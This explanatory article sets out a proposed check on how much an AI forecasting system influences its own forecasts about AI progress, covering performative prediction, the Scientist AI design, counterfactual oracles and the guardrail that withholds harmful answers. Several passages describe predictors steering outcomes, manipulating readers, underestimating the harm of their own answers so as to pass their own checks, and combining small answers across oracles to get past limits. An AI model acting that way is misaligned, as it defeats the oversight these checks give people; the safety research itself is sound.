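# Estimating an AI predictor's influence on its own AI forecasts by comparing worlds with and without it

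## What problem is the comparison meant to solve?

An AI forecast is a forecast about AI, such as when AI systems will reach some capability or how likely a legislature is to pass an AI law. An AI system that makes such a forecast may also influence the outcome it forecasts. Its owners, their investors and their competitors may behave differently because the system exists, and people who read its forecasts may act on them. One proposed check is to ask the system for the same forecast twice, once supposing that it exists and once supposing that it does not, and compare the two answers.

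Suppose a leading AI lab has built a predictor, an AI system that answers questions with probabilities and takes no other action. The managers ask it whether AI systems will do most of the research at a leading AI lab by the end of 2028, and they base the lab's spending plans on the answer. If the probability is high, they will buy more computing power for automated research and hire fewer researchers. The predictor answers 60 percent (the numbers in this example are invented). People do propose planning around such questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, suggests that planners who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research. Language models did the primary drafting of that report, under human direction,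 so AI systems already influence how people think about AI forecasts.

The predictor's existence can affect the 2028 outcome. Investors may put more money into a lab that owns such a tool, and rivals may hurry to build their own. The lab's researchers may consult it every day about which experiments are likely to work, which may speed up their research. All of this could happen even if nobody asked the question about 2028.

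It can also affect the outcome through its answer to that question. The managers read "60 percent" and buy the computers, which makes automated research more likely. If the lab publishes the figure, a rival may match the spending. A legislator who reads it may press for limits on automated research, which would make it less likely.

A performative prediction changes the thing it predicts when people learn of it and act on it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the subject, uses the example of road traffic: a service predicts light traffic on a route, drivers switch to it, and the route fills up. Video recommendations tend to make the prediction more likely to come true, because a site that expects a visitor to like a video displays it prominently, which encourages the visitor to watch it. As early as 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any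 authoritative economic forecast would set off economic activity that undermined it. Performative prediction covers only the influence of the answer, but a check on the predictor's influence also has to cover the investment, the rivalry and the faster research, which would remain even if the managers kept the 60 percent answer secret.

### A predictor without goals

The problem exists even if a predictor has no stake in fast AI progress, and so no motive to shade its answers upward. A design for such a predictor shows why.

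The design is the Scientist AI of LawZero, a nonprofit research organization founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats agency as a matter of degree with three components: the range of actions open to a system, its tendency to favor some outcomes over others, and its intelligence. LawZero plans to limit the range of actions and the preferences while making the system as intelligent as possible. Such a system is "non-agentic" and can model people who scheme and plan, much as a historian can, without scheming or planning itself.

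In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require a step called contextualization, which sorts every record in the training data into one of two kinds. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else counts as a communication act, meaning that somebody said something at a certain place and time. Suppose that the head of the lab told an interviewer that AI would do most of the lab's research by 2028. The dataset would record that the head of the lab made this claim in the interview. Whether the claim is true would remain an unobserved variable, and the system would have to estimate its probability from all the other evidence. This matters for AI forecasts because much of the available text comes from people with a product to sell or a cause to advance.

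Trained on such data, the predictor gives a probability for any statement. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses the example "it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030", to which the predictor might answer 0.05. Language models compute the probability of the next word in a text, which can be high even when the claim that word completes is false. The Scientist AI aims to compute the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability reached by starting from a broad range of possible causal accounts of the world, giving each an initial weight, and then reweighting them by how well they explain the data. The reweighted accounts make up the predictor's world model, from which it computes its answers. For a difficult question, a component called the Explainer can propose unobserved facts that bear on the answer, and the predictor averages over the ways those facts might turn out. For the 2028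 question, one such fact might be whether a chip shortage will limit how many experiments a lab can run.

The last element is a restriction on training. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a predictor whose forecasts affect the world can reduce its error in two ways. It can learn to fit the world better as it stands, or it can steer the world toward a state that fits its forecasts. LawZero illustrates steering with a footballer at the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose, plays for Brazil, and throws the game. To remove any reward for steering, Bengio and colleagues forbid every training signal that favors a version of the predictor because of the effects of its answers. The ban covers the training objective, the rule for updating the system and the choice of which saved version to keep. The predictor trains on a fixed dataset. Records of any visible effects its answers have may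 enter the dataset for a later training run, but they are never used to reward or penalize the predictor in the current run.

Even if all of this works, the managers still read "60 percent" and buy the computers. The restriction on training removes a reason for the predictor to steer events, but it doesn't stop people from acting on an honest answer. In an earlier paper on the Scientist AI, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) concede that even a system that only answers questions affects the world, because its users make decisions with the answers. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, goes further and argues that this influence is the purpose of forecasting, since people consult a forecaster in order to be influenced by the answer. Heitzig's example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is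 to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how hard everyone works and how much money the startup receives. A confident answer partly makes itself true, while a bleak one partly makes itself false. The 2028 forecast is nearly the same case, with an AI lab in place of the startup.

The predictor's existence matters at least as much, and its designers intend it to have an influence. The 2025 paper lists three uses for a Scientist AI: speeding up science, checking the actions of less trustworthy AI systems, and helping researchers build more intelligent AI safely. A predictor that succeeded at the third would contribute to AI progress, so its forecasts of that progress would have to account for its own effect.

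Fornasiere and colleagues note that a predictor that ignores the effects of its own estimates risks systematic error. In the example, it would overlook the computers that the managers buy after reading its answer. A good forecast of AI progress therefore includes the predictor's influence, but readers can't tell from a single number like 60 percent how much of it is due to that influence.

### Two ways of supposing something

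To separate out that share, we have to get the world model's probabilities under the supposition that some fact about the predictor is different. There are two ways to make that supposition, and they can give different probabilities.

Conditioning means treating the supposition as news and updating one's beliefs about everything connected with it. For example, a visitor to an unfamiliar town who sees a long queue outside a restaurant concludes that the food is probably good, that a newspaper may have praised the place, and that a table will take an hour. The visitor has updated beliefs about both the causes and the effects of the queue.

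Intervention means supposing that somebody sets the fact from outside, which changes its effects but not its causes. If the restaurant's owner pays thirty people to stand at the door, the wait for a table is still long, and passers-by may still join the line out of curiosity. But the food is no better than before, and a visitor who knows about the payment learns nothing about the cooking from the line. The standard notation is do(...), as in do(queue = long).

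The same distinction applies to a predictor's answers. Suppose the managers learn that a rival's predictor gave the 2028 event a 90 percent probability. This suggests that the rival has seen strong evidence, perhaps from its own recent progress, so the managers should revise their view of what the rival has already achieved. Now suppose instead that an intruder broke into the rival's system and overwrote the output with 90 percent, an intervention written as do(answer = 0.9). This can't change the rival's past progress, only the events that follow from people reading the number.

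Bengio and colleagues treat learning from the dataset as conditioning, which changes beliefs but not the world, and releasing an answer as an action, which calls for the do(...) treatment. They require their predictor to be able to answer questions of the form "how likely is this event, given do(answer = q)?" Supposing do(answer = q) can change its probabilities for the future but must not change those for the past. They suggest teaching this partly with toy cases, in which researchers deliberately let predictions change outcomes and add the results to the training data.

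### The proposal

The comparison applies these tools to the predictor itself. The world model first estimates the probability of the event supposing that the predictor exists and people consult it (the with-predictor answer, p1). It then estimates the probability of the same event supposing that the predictor is absent, in some stated sense of "absent" (the without-predictor answer, p0). If the gap between p1 and p0, measured on a stated scale, exceeds a threshold set in advance, the forecast is flagged.

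The comparison is meant to show readers how much a forecast depends on the predictor's own influence. Suppose a lab's predictor gives 60 percent for p1 and 40 percent for p0. By these estimates, a third of the 60 percent depends on the lab's managers having the predictor and acting on its forecasts. If they cite the 60 percent as evidence that automation is coming and that they must therefore spend, their reasoning is partly circular, because their expected spending is one reason the figure is so high. If p0 were 58 percent, they could treat the forecast as mostly information about outside factors such as chips, methods and other labs' work. Investors and regulators who read the published figure have the same interest in knowing which case applies.

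A forecast can be correct even when the gap is wide. Sixty percent may be exactly the right probability for the managers' world, where the predictor exists and they consult it. A wide gap also doesn't show that the predictor is manipulating anyone, because a system with no preferences can have a large effect on a lab that plans its budget around the system's forecasts. Since both answers come from the same world model, the gap is only an estimate of influence, and its accuracy depends on how well the model predicts the behavior of labs, investors and governments.

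The managers cannot measure the influence directly, because they will only see one of the two worlds. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), an analysis of how prediction markets affect politics, describes the same obstacle for election odds. Donors, news organizations and political operatives respond to polls, debates, party data and market prices all at once. To isolate the effect of the prices, a researcher would need either an event that moved them for unrelated reasons or statistical methods that the literature does not yet offer. Measuring the influence of a forecast about a handful of AI labs is harder still, because there are far fewer cases to learn from. Asking a world model to compare the two worlds is a substitute for evidence that nobody can collect, so the comparison is worth making but should not be relied on too heavily.

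Most parts of the comparison have already been published. Bengio and colleagues (2025) suggest predicting what would happen in an imagined world where the Scientist AI either does not exist or does not affect anything else, which is close to p0. The 2026 paper contains the do(...) questions and a safety check that compares releasing an answer with withholding it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows why it can help to ask for two probabilities instead of one. In its example, people take a precaution whenever the forecast probability of an event exceeds 50 percent. The event always happens without the precaution and never happens with it. No single forecast can then be correct, but a pair of forecasts, one with the precaution and one without, can be. Sarma and colleagues want conditional forecasts because decision-makers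 can learn little from a bare 20 percent chance about whether their actions would change it. The comparison also uses a pair of conditional forecasts, one with the predictor present and one with it absent.

As of December 2026, there was no known test or full implementation of the comparison. The Scientist AI is also unfinished. The 2026 paper states what contextualization must achieve, but it doesn't give a completed algorithm and leaves empirical validation to future work. Fornasiere and colleagues propose training their system on questions about what would happen if it gave one answer or another, and they describe evaluating such questions accurately as an open problem. The without-predictor answer requires more than that, because it depends on what would happen if the whole system were absent, not just one of its outputs.

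## How are the two answers turned into a warning?

The comparison produces two probabilities, and somebody has to decide when they are far enough apart to matter. A lab that picks its scale or threshold after seeing the answers can get almost any verdict it likes, so it has to settle the procedure first. For the 2028 question the steps would be:

1. Fix the event and its date. "AI systems do most of the research at a leading AI lab by the end of 2028" needs a definition of "most", a list of labs and somebody to judge the outcome.
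2. Choose a scale for the gap and a threshold on that scale.
3. Write the two suppositions in matching words, and name the kind of absence that p0 assumes, since a silent predictor and one that nobody built leave different worlds behind.
4. Put each question to the world model several times, and average the results to get p1 and p0.
5. Calculate the gap and compare it with the threshold.
6. Report both answers, the baseline, the scale and the gap, and flag the forecast if the gap exceeds the threshold.

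Finding p1 takes care because the managers react to the figure the predictor gives them. Bengio and colleagues therefore set the consistency condition that a released probability q must equal the probability the predictor would give under do(answer = q). Suppose a higher figure leads to more spending, so that releasing q makes the probability of the event 0.45 + 0.25q. Releasing 50 percent would make the probability 57.5 percent, and releasing 57.5 percent would make it about 59.4 percent. Repeating this step leads to 60 percent, where the released figure and the resulting probability are equal.

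Some questions have several consistent answers. If the managers spend heavily only when the forecast is above 50 percent, 30 percent and 70 percent might both be consistent. With p0 at 42 percent, the first answer gives a gap of minus 12 points and the second a gap of plus 28. Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited criteria for choosing among such answers, and reporting the gap for each would be sensible. Other questions have no consistent answer, like the earlier example of a precaution that people take only when the forecast is above 50 percent, so there is no single p1 to compare with p0.

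### Four scales

Suppose that p1 for the 2028 question is 0.60 and p0 is 0.42. The simplest scale is the difference, p1 − p0, which is 18 percentage points. The ratio, p1/p0, is 1.43. The attributable fraction, (p1 − p0)/p1, is the share of p1 that disappears when the predictor is removed, here 0.30. The fourth scale is the difference between the natural logarithms of the odds, where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds are 1.5 with the predictor and about 0.72 without it, which gives a difference of 0.73.

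Suppose the managers also ask about a rarer event, whether a national legislature will ban automated AI research by the end of 2028. The predictor gives 2 percent with itself in the world and 0.5 percent without it, perhaps because its forecasts would alarm some legislators.

| Scale | Formula | Automated research (0.60 and 0.42) | Ban (0.02 and 0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | p1 − p0 | 0.18 | 0.015 |
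| Ratio | p1/p0 | 1.43 | 4 |
| Attributable fraction | (p1 − p0)/p1 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Difference in log-odds | ln[p1/(1 − p1)] − ln[p0/(1 − p0)] | 0.73 | 1.40 |

A threshold of 0.10 on the difference flags the research forecast but not the ban forecast. A threshold of 2 on the ratio, or of 1 on the log-odds, does the reverse. The ratio and the attributable fraction always flag the same forecasts if their thresholds match, because the fraction equals 1 minus 1/ratio.

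Medical researchers have argued about this choice for decades. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) uses data on a blood-pressure treatment that cuts the five-year risk of stroke to 0.6 times its former level, both in patients at moderate risk and in patients at mild risk. The treatment works equally well in both groups when measured by the ratio, but the difference is 8 percentage points for moderate-risk patients and 0.6 for mild-risk patients. Doctors must therefore treat 13 moderate-risk patients to prevent one stroke, or 167 mild-risk patients. The paper also cites two studies in which the choice of scale affected how likely physicians were to treat a patient.

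Another weakness of the ratio is that it depends on whether the question asks about an event or its absence. If the managers ask whether the legislature will refrain from a ban, the answers are 0.98 and 0.995, and the ratio is 0.985, which looks like no influence. If they ask whether AI systems will fail to take over most research, the answers are 0.40 and 0.58, and the ratio is 0.69. So the ban looks more affected than automated research when the questions ask about the events, but less affected when they ask about their absence. *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (2021) finds that such reversals can affect the ratio but not the difference or the odds ratio. Swapping an event for its absence only changes the sign of the difference, whether it is measured in probability or log-odds.

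Log-odds also reflect how much room a probability has to move. A rise of 1.5 points is trivial from 42 percent but quadruples a probability of 0.5 percent. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI forecasting agent that adjusted a starting probability for new evidence, either by multiplying the odds or by adding and subtracting points. On 37 prediction-market questions, multiplying the odds gave a slightly lower average squared error (0.076 against 0.081). Adding or subtracting points can also push a probability below 0 or above 100 percent, which multiplying the odds never does.

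The drawback of log-odds is that they are very sensitive to small changes in probability near 0 and 1, where a world model's estimates are hard to trust. Bengio and colleagues use log-odds for their safety check, so they clip extreme probabilities, raising any below a small floor to that floor. A 1 percent floor would raise p0 for the ban from 0.005 to 0.01 and cut the gap from 1.40 to 0.70, slightly less than the gap for automated research.

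The right scale depends on the purpose. Managers who budget in proportion to a probability should use the difference in probability, while an official who worries about rare disasters should use the difference in log-odds. A lab could set a threshold on each scale and flag a forecast that exceeds either, though this would cause more false alarms.

### Negative gaps, dates and quantities

The gap is negative when the predictor makes the event less likely. That may be what the user wants. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a patient's risk of a disease in order to prevent it. Likewise, a lab might ask how likely intruders are to steal one of its models this year, and tighten security after reading the answer.

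Suppose that p1 for the theft is 0.20 and p0 is 0.35. The difference is −0.15 and the log-odds difference is −0.77, each the same size as for a rise from 0.20 to 0.35. But the attributable fraction is −0.75 for the fall and 0.43 for the rise, so a threshold of 0.5 on its size would flag the fall but not the rise. For a negative gap it makes more sense to use (p0 − p1)/p0, the share of the without-predictor probability that the predictor removes, which is 0.43 here.

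The threshold should apply to the size of the gap, and the report should state the sign. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues' safety check compares the log-odds of a specified harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it withholds the answer, and counts any reduction in harm as zero. That makes sense when the only decision is whether to withhold the answer, but someone trying to learn how much a forecast depends on the predictor needs the reductions as well.

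Many AI forecasts concern a date or a quantity, and a single yes-or-no question can miss much of the predictor's influence on them. Suppose that, with the predictor, the probability that AI systems have taken over most of the research by the end of 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030 is 35, 60, 75 and 85 percent, respectively. Without it, the probabilities are 25, 42, 58 and 72 percent. The predictor moves the median date from 2029 to 2028. The largest gap is 18 points, at the end of 2028. The four yearly gaps add up to 0.58 years, so the predictor brings the event forward by about seven months on average, if every date after 2030 counts as 2031.

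The attributable fraction also changes with the date, falling from 30 percent at the end of 2028 to 15 percent at the end of 2030. *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* similarly defines the fraction for diseases as a function of age, because the share of cases due to smoking by age 50 may differ from the share by age 80. A lab that wanted a small number could ask about a later year.

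Even the median can miss a predictor's influence, because the predictor might make a very early date more likely by speeding up research and a very late date more likely by provoking a ban, yet leave the median unchanged. A lab should therefore compare the whole distributions, for example by the largest gap between the two series. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026), which extends causal attribution from yes-or-no outcomes to quantities, also warns that dividing a quantity into categories loses information.

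### Setting the threshold

A world model is unlikely to give the same answer every time, so some gaps between the two answers will be noise. Cao and colleagues found that their agent, when built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, used the same mathematical method for about 92 percent of its stock-price forecasts. But it estimated a key input, the stock's volatility, sometimes from past prices and sometimes from option prices. Two runs on one question could differ for the same reason. The stock questions resolved within a week, and answers about 2028 might vary more.

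The wording of the two suppositions can add to the noise. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 language models how likely a stock's return was to fall within various ranges. In one particularly bad case, a model gave 40 percent for one range, 38.3 percent for the range next to it and 81.7 percent for the two together, though the first two numbers add up to 78.3. They measured such incoherence by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the stated probabilities, and found that irrelevant details in the prompt could raise that profit about tenfold. The two suppositions in the comparison can't have identical wording, so part of the gap between the answers may come from the phrasing.

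The noise in the gap depends on the errors of both answers and on how closely those errors move together. If the standard errors are s1 and s0 and their correlation is r, the standard error of the gap is

√(s1² + s0² − 2·r·s1·s0).

With an error of 0.05 in each answer, the gap has an error of about 0.07 if the two errors are independent and about 0.03 if their correlation is 0.8. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) describes a common convention for comparing language models, which is to take a difference seriously when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Noise alone would produce a difference that large about 5 percent of the time. The threshold for the gap would then be 0.14 with independent errors and 0.06 with correlated ones. A gap of 0.18 exceeds both thresholds, and a gap of 0.10 exceeds only the one for correlated errors.

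The errors in p1 and p0 will be somewhat correlated even if nothing is done to link them. If the world model overestimates the supply of chips, it will probably overestimate both p1 and p0, and much of the error will cancel in the gap between them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons of language models for a similar reason, since even unrelated models tend to do well and badly on the same questions.

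A lab can also raise the correlation deliberately. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) has two models use the same source of randomness as they generate text. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) reuses the random values behind a text to generate an altered version of it, and notes that setting the same random seed isn't enough. Similarly, when the Scientist AI's Explainer proposes unobserved facts, the Scientist AI could use the same sample of facts for both answers, as long as the predictor has no influence on them. The sample could include the size of an existing chip factory, for example, but not the lab's future budget, which the predictor could influence.

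The lab can measure the noise by running the comparison on cases where it knows the right result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method that compared two samples from the same model, then tested a condition known to have no effect and others known to have one. For a predictor, the lab could ask the with-predictor question twice and see how far the answers differ. It could also compare the answers with and without the predictor on whether it will rain in Montreal on a given day, where the gap should be close to zero, and on whether the lab will cite the predictor's forecasts in its next annual plan, where the gap should be large.

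These trials are worth running because stated errors are often too small. The same paper cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models understate their standard errors by 40 to 60 percent. If the true error of each answer were 0.10 instead of 0.05, the threshold with independent errors would be 0.28, and the gap of 0.18 would no longer count as a warning.

A gap below the threshold doesn't show that the predictor has little influence. With independent errors of 0.05, a measured gap of 0.05 is compatible with a true gap from about −0.09 to 0.19. Before calling a forecast unaffected, the lab should check that this whole range falls within the limits it has set for a negligible gap. If it doesn't, the comparison was too noisy to tell whether the forecast was affected.

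Enough repetitions would reduce the random part of the error until even a one-point gap stood out. But such a gap might be impossible to confirm in the world. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) study cases where an experimenter can assign predictions at random and watch whether the outcomes differ. By their formula, detecting the difference between 60 and 42 percent takes about 60 trials in each group, but detecting the difference between 60 and 58 percent takes more than 4,600. They call the cases that a given number of trials can't settle "regions of indistinguishability". There will be only one 2028, so a threshold of one or two points would require precision that nobody could check.

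The threshold also has to reflect the decision at stake. Suppose the managers will buy the extra computers at any probability above 50 percent. Answers of 0.60 and 0.42 would then lead to opposite decisions, while answers of 0.90 and 0.72, which are also 18 points apart, would both lead the managers to buy. A lab that knows its decision rule should also flag any forecast whose two answers fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, provided the gap is larger than the noise.

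Small gaps can also add up. Bengio and colleagues use one threshold for releasing a single answer, which they set cautiously to allow for estimation error, and another for the system's deployment as a whole. The comparison needs a similar pair of thresholds. Suppose a lab releases 50 forecasts, each of which adds 0.05 to the log-odds of an event that starts at 1 percent. Each forecast is far below a threshold of 1, but if the effects add up, the probability rises to about 11 percent.

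### Effects that cancel

A predictor can have a large influence and still leave no gap between p1 and p0. Suppose the lab publishes its 2028 forecast. The lab spends more in response to it, which raises the probability of automated research by 15 points, but legislators who read the forecast pass new legal limits that lower the probability by 15. Both p1 and p0 are 0.60, so the gap is zero even though the predictor changed the lab's budget and the law.

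Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out the limits that two such probabilities place on how often the predictor changes the outcome. If p1 and p0 are both 0.60, the predictor may never change whether the event happens, or it may cause the event in 40 percent of possible futures and prevent it in another 40 percent. Knowing p1 and p0 isn't enough to tell which is true. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, extend this kind of result to an AI system's own beliefs about harm. They show that the average outcomes of two decisions give only upper and lower limits on how often the system expects one of them to make things worse.

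*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) measures how far a company, such as a video platform, can change its users' behavior. To keep opposite changes from canceling out, it first takes the distance between each user's behavior with and without some action by the company, then averages those distances over users. If the action makes half the users watch an hour more and the other half an hour less, average viewing stays the same, but the measured change is one hour per user.

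The lab can't average a forecast about 2028 over many users, but it can ask about intermediate events, such as whether its computing budget will double, whether a rival will announce its own predictor, or whether a legislature will restrict automated research. In the example, there would be a wide gap for both the budget and the law, even though there is none for the final outcome. The lab could also ask for p1 and p0 assuming in both cases that no new law passes, which would reveal the effect of the spending.

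Asking more questions produces more false alarms. With 20 questions and a threshold of 1.96 standard errors, noise alone would produce about one flag on average. Raising the threshold to about three standard errors would bring the chance of any false flag back to roughly 5 percent. Choosing the questions beforehand is also better, because a lab that keeps adding them will eventually find a gap by chance.

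### What a share means

An attributable fraction of 30 percent describes only what would change if the predictor were absent. It can be misread as meaning that the predictor is responsible for 30 percent of the outcome and other causes for the remaining 70. Epidemiologists, who use the same fraction for diseases as climate scientists do for heat waves, have long had to correct this mistake. The major risk factors for breast cancer have an attributable fraction of about 25 percent, and *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes how people took this to imply that the other 75 percent of the disease had no known cause.

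Shares for different causes can overlap. Suppose the probability of automated research by 2028 is 60 percent, but would be 12 percent without a new generation of chips. The chips' share is then 80 percent and the predictor's is 30, which adds up to 110 percent. The total can exceed 100 percent because in some possible futures the event needs both the chips and the predictor, and those futures count in full toward each share. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* gives a medical example, in which a heart attack due to smoking, inactivity and poor diet together counts toward all three. Shares can overlap in the same way when several labs have their own predictors.

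The shares can fail to add up even without any overlap. A worked example in *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* has two exposures, and nobody has both. Their separate fractions are 0.167 and 0.375, which sum to 0.542, but the fraction for the two together is only 0.445. *Quantifying the fatal and non-fatal burden of disease*, from the Global Burden of Disease study, combines fractions by multiplying the parts that remain and subtracting the product from 1. For the chips and the predictor, that gives 1 − (0.2 × 0.7), or 86 percent. A more direct method is to use a world model to estimate the probability with both absent.

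Tian and Pearl show that two assumptions are needed to read the 30 percent as the chance that, if AI systems do take over most research by 2028, this wouldn't have happened without the predictor. The first is that nothing distorts the comparison by influencing both the predictor's presence and the event. The do(...) form of the supposition should ensure this. The second is that the predictor never prevents an event that would otherwise have happened. Legal limits prompted by a forecast would break this second assumption. The 30 percent would then be only a minimum, and with p1 at 0.60 and p0 at 0.42 the true chance could be as high as 97 percent.

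Some courts have relied on this kind of minimum, treating a ratio above 2 as evidence that an exposure more likely than not caused a person's illness, since the fraction is then above one half. The ban has a ratio of 4, so by that standard the predictor would count as its cause if it passed, even though the predictor raised its probability by only 1.5 percentage points. A lab that reports a share should therefore print p1 and p0 next to it.

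## Which world without the predictor is meant?

The 42 percent for p0 is the probability of automated research by 2028 in a world where the lab never built its predictor. The managers could instead have asked about a world where the predictor gave no answer about 2028 but still answered other questions, or one where it answered no questions at all. The same world model would give a different p0 for each of these worlds, while p1 stayed at 60 percent, so a reported gap between the two means little unless the lab says which baseline it used.

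### Five kinds of absence

The table lists five baselines, ordered by how much they take away.

| Baseline | What it removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Silent on this question | The answer about 2028 | The predictor's other answers, and everyone's knowledge that it works |
| Silent on every question | All of its answers | A working predictor, and the reactions of investors and rivals to it |
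| Built but never switched on | Any evidence that it works | The money spent on it, and the skills the lab gained by building it |
| Never built, rivals free to fill the place | The whole project | Other labs' predictors, including any they build instead |
| Never built, no equivalent anywhere | Every predictor of this kind | Human forecasters and other kinds of AI |

If the predictor is silent on this question, the managers rely on their own guess instead of hearing "60 percent". Silence isn't the same as a forecast of zero percent. In the earlier example, releasing a probability q made the probability of the event 0.45 + 0.25q. If the managers guess 36 percent and spend as they would on a forecast of 36 percent, the probability of the event is 54 percent.

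If the predictor answers no questions, the lab's researchers also lose its advice about experiments, and the probability might be 50 percent. Investors and rivals still know that the lab owns a working predictor. If nobody ever switched it on, investors and rivals know only that the lab built one, and investors may pay less for an untested system.

If the lab never built the predictor, the reactions of investors and rivals disappear too, and the probability is 42 percent. The lab would also have kept the engineers, chips and money that went into the project, and might have used them to automate its research. That would raise the probability, so the 42 percent is the net result of opposite effects. This baseline also assumes that rivals could have built similar predictors, which might have had many of the same effects. The last baseline excludes those predictors as well.

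### Silence on one question

In most published designs, the world without the predictor is one where it stays silent on a single question, perhaps because a lab can bring this about just by hiding an answer. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a design called the counterfactual oracle to stop an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, from manipulating people through its answers. A random event called an erasure occasionally hides the answer from everyone. When this happens, an automated system later rewards the oracle for accuracy. When there is no erasure, people read the answer but the oracle gets no reward. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. In the paper's notation, this prediction is E(F | E), the expected value of a quantity F given the erasure E.

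Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Whenever people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the predicted profit. A company that would have earned 6 without a prediction earned 7.8 when the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for the hidden predictions but not for the published ones.

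In this example, the with-predictor answer is 10.5, the only prediction that would have stayed correct after publication, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The without-predictor answer is 6. The actual profit of 7.8 matches neither, because it resulted from somebody publishing the without-predictor answer as a forecast.

Heitzig objects to such forecasts because anyone who reads the answer knows that the supposition "I never learn this answer" is false, so the answer describes the wrong world. That is a good argument against publishing p0 alone, but the comparison reports p0 only as a reference point for p1. Heitzig's own proposal also needs a similar baseline, the probability of the event if the oracle refuses to answer. Under a mild assumption, his oracle would report the range from that baseline to the self-fulfilling probability. For the 2028 question, the range would be 54 to 60 percent,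 and its width, 6 percentage points, is the gap for silence.

The comparison needs the predictor to be silent only in an imagined world. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* the silence is sometimes real, because the oracle learns only when its answer is actually erased. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures occur only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the counterfactual oracle as a twin network, a diagram that puts the actual world next to a world where no one reads the answer. The oracle's reward depends only on the second world, so it gains nothing by influencing the actual one. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the Scientist AI to suppose that its output is deleted immediately.

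The supposition still has to rule out other sources of the same answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle predicts this, its answer will describe a world where people have read the second oracle's answer. The lab's managers could cause the same problem by rewording the question about 2028 or asking another company's model. If p0 is supposed to show what happens when they get no answer from any AI system, the question has to include that condition.

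### The Scientist AI's guardrail

The safety check on the Scientist AI's answers, called the guardrail, also uses silence on one question as its baseline. Bengio and colleagues define it with the expression

logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(no prediction)).

H is a harmful event that the designers have specified in advance, and Q is the predictor's own probability. The context c contains the background to the question and can include earlier questions. The number q is the answer the system is about to release. Under do(release q), the system releases q, while its rule for every other question stays the same. Under do(no prediction), it returns a symbol meaning "no answer" instead. The logit of a probability is its log-odds, so the expression is a difference in log-odds for H. If this difference reaches a threshold α, the system withholds the answer.

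In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives a probability of 55 percent. The guardrail estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this number would cause a harm on the designers' list, and the system returns no answer.

The formula also requires the chance of harm if the system stays silent, which the example leaves out. If that chance were 5 percent, the gap in log-odds would be about 2.1. If it were 30 percent, perhaps because the user already had the same information from a textbook, the gap would be zero and the guardrail would release the answer, even though the situation was just as dangerous. The guardrail measures only the harm that an answer adds, and it relies on silence being a safe default.

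The guardrail and the comparison also concern different events. The guardrail would estimate how the answer "60 percent" affects some specified harm, such as the theft of a model, while the comparison estimates how it affects automated research. A forecast could have a wide gap and still pass the guardrail easily, because the designers might not have listed faster automation of research as a harm.

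### Silence on every question

When the guardrail checks one answer, both of the worlds it compares contain the predictor's other answers. The effects of those other answers are present on both sides and largely drop out of the subtraction. A system could therefore pass the check thousands of times and still do serious harm overall. To cover this, Bengio and colleagues define a similar quantity for the whole deployment:

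logit P(H | do(guarded answers)) − logit P(H | do(no predictions at all)).

Under do(guarded answers), the system answers every question except those the guardrail blocks. Under the baseline, do(no predictions at all), it never answers any question. The predictor counts as dangerous if the difference between the two exceeds A_safe, the threshold for the whole deployment.

P stands for the ideal Bayesian posterior, which the predictor only approximates. Bengio and colleagues use it here because they worry most about predictors that underestimate the harm of their own answers. Such a predictor would pass if it judged its own deployment. Nobody can calculate the ideal posterior exactly, so this version works as a definition in a safety proof but not as a measurement. A lab that wants a gap for silence on every question has to use its predictor's own world model, with whatever errors it contains.

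Individually harmless answers can cause harm when they accumulate over time or when someone combines them. Bengio and colleagues describe a mental health chatbot whose replies each look acceptable but, over a long series, gradually make users more vulnerable. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine splitting a question with 1,024 possible answers between two oracles, each of which can send only five bits of information. Five bits may be too few to do any harm, but the two messages together contain ten bits, which is enough to identify one of the 1,024 answers.

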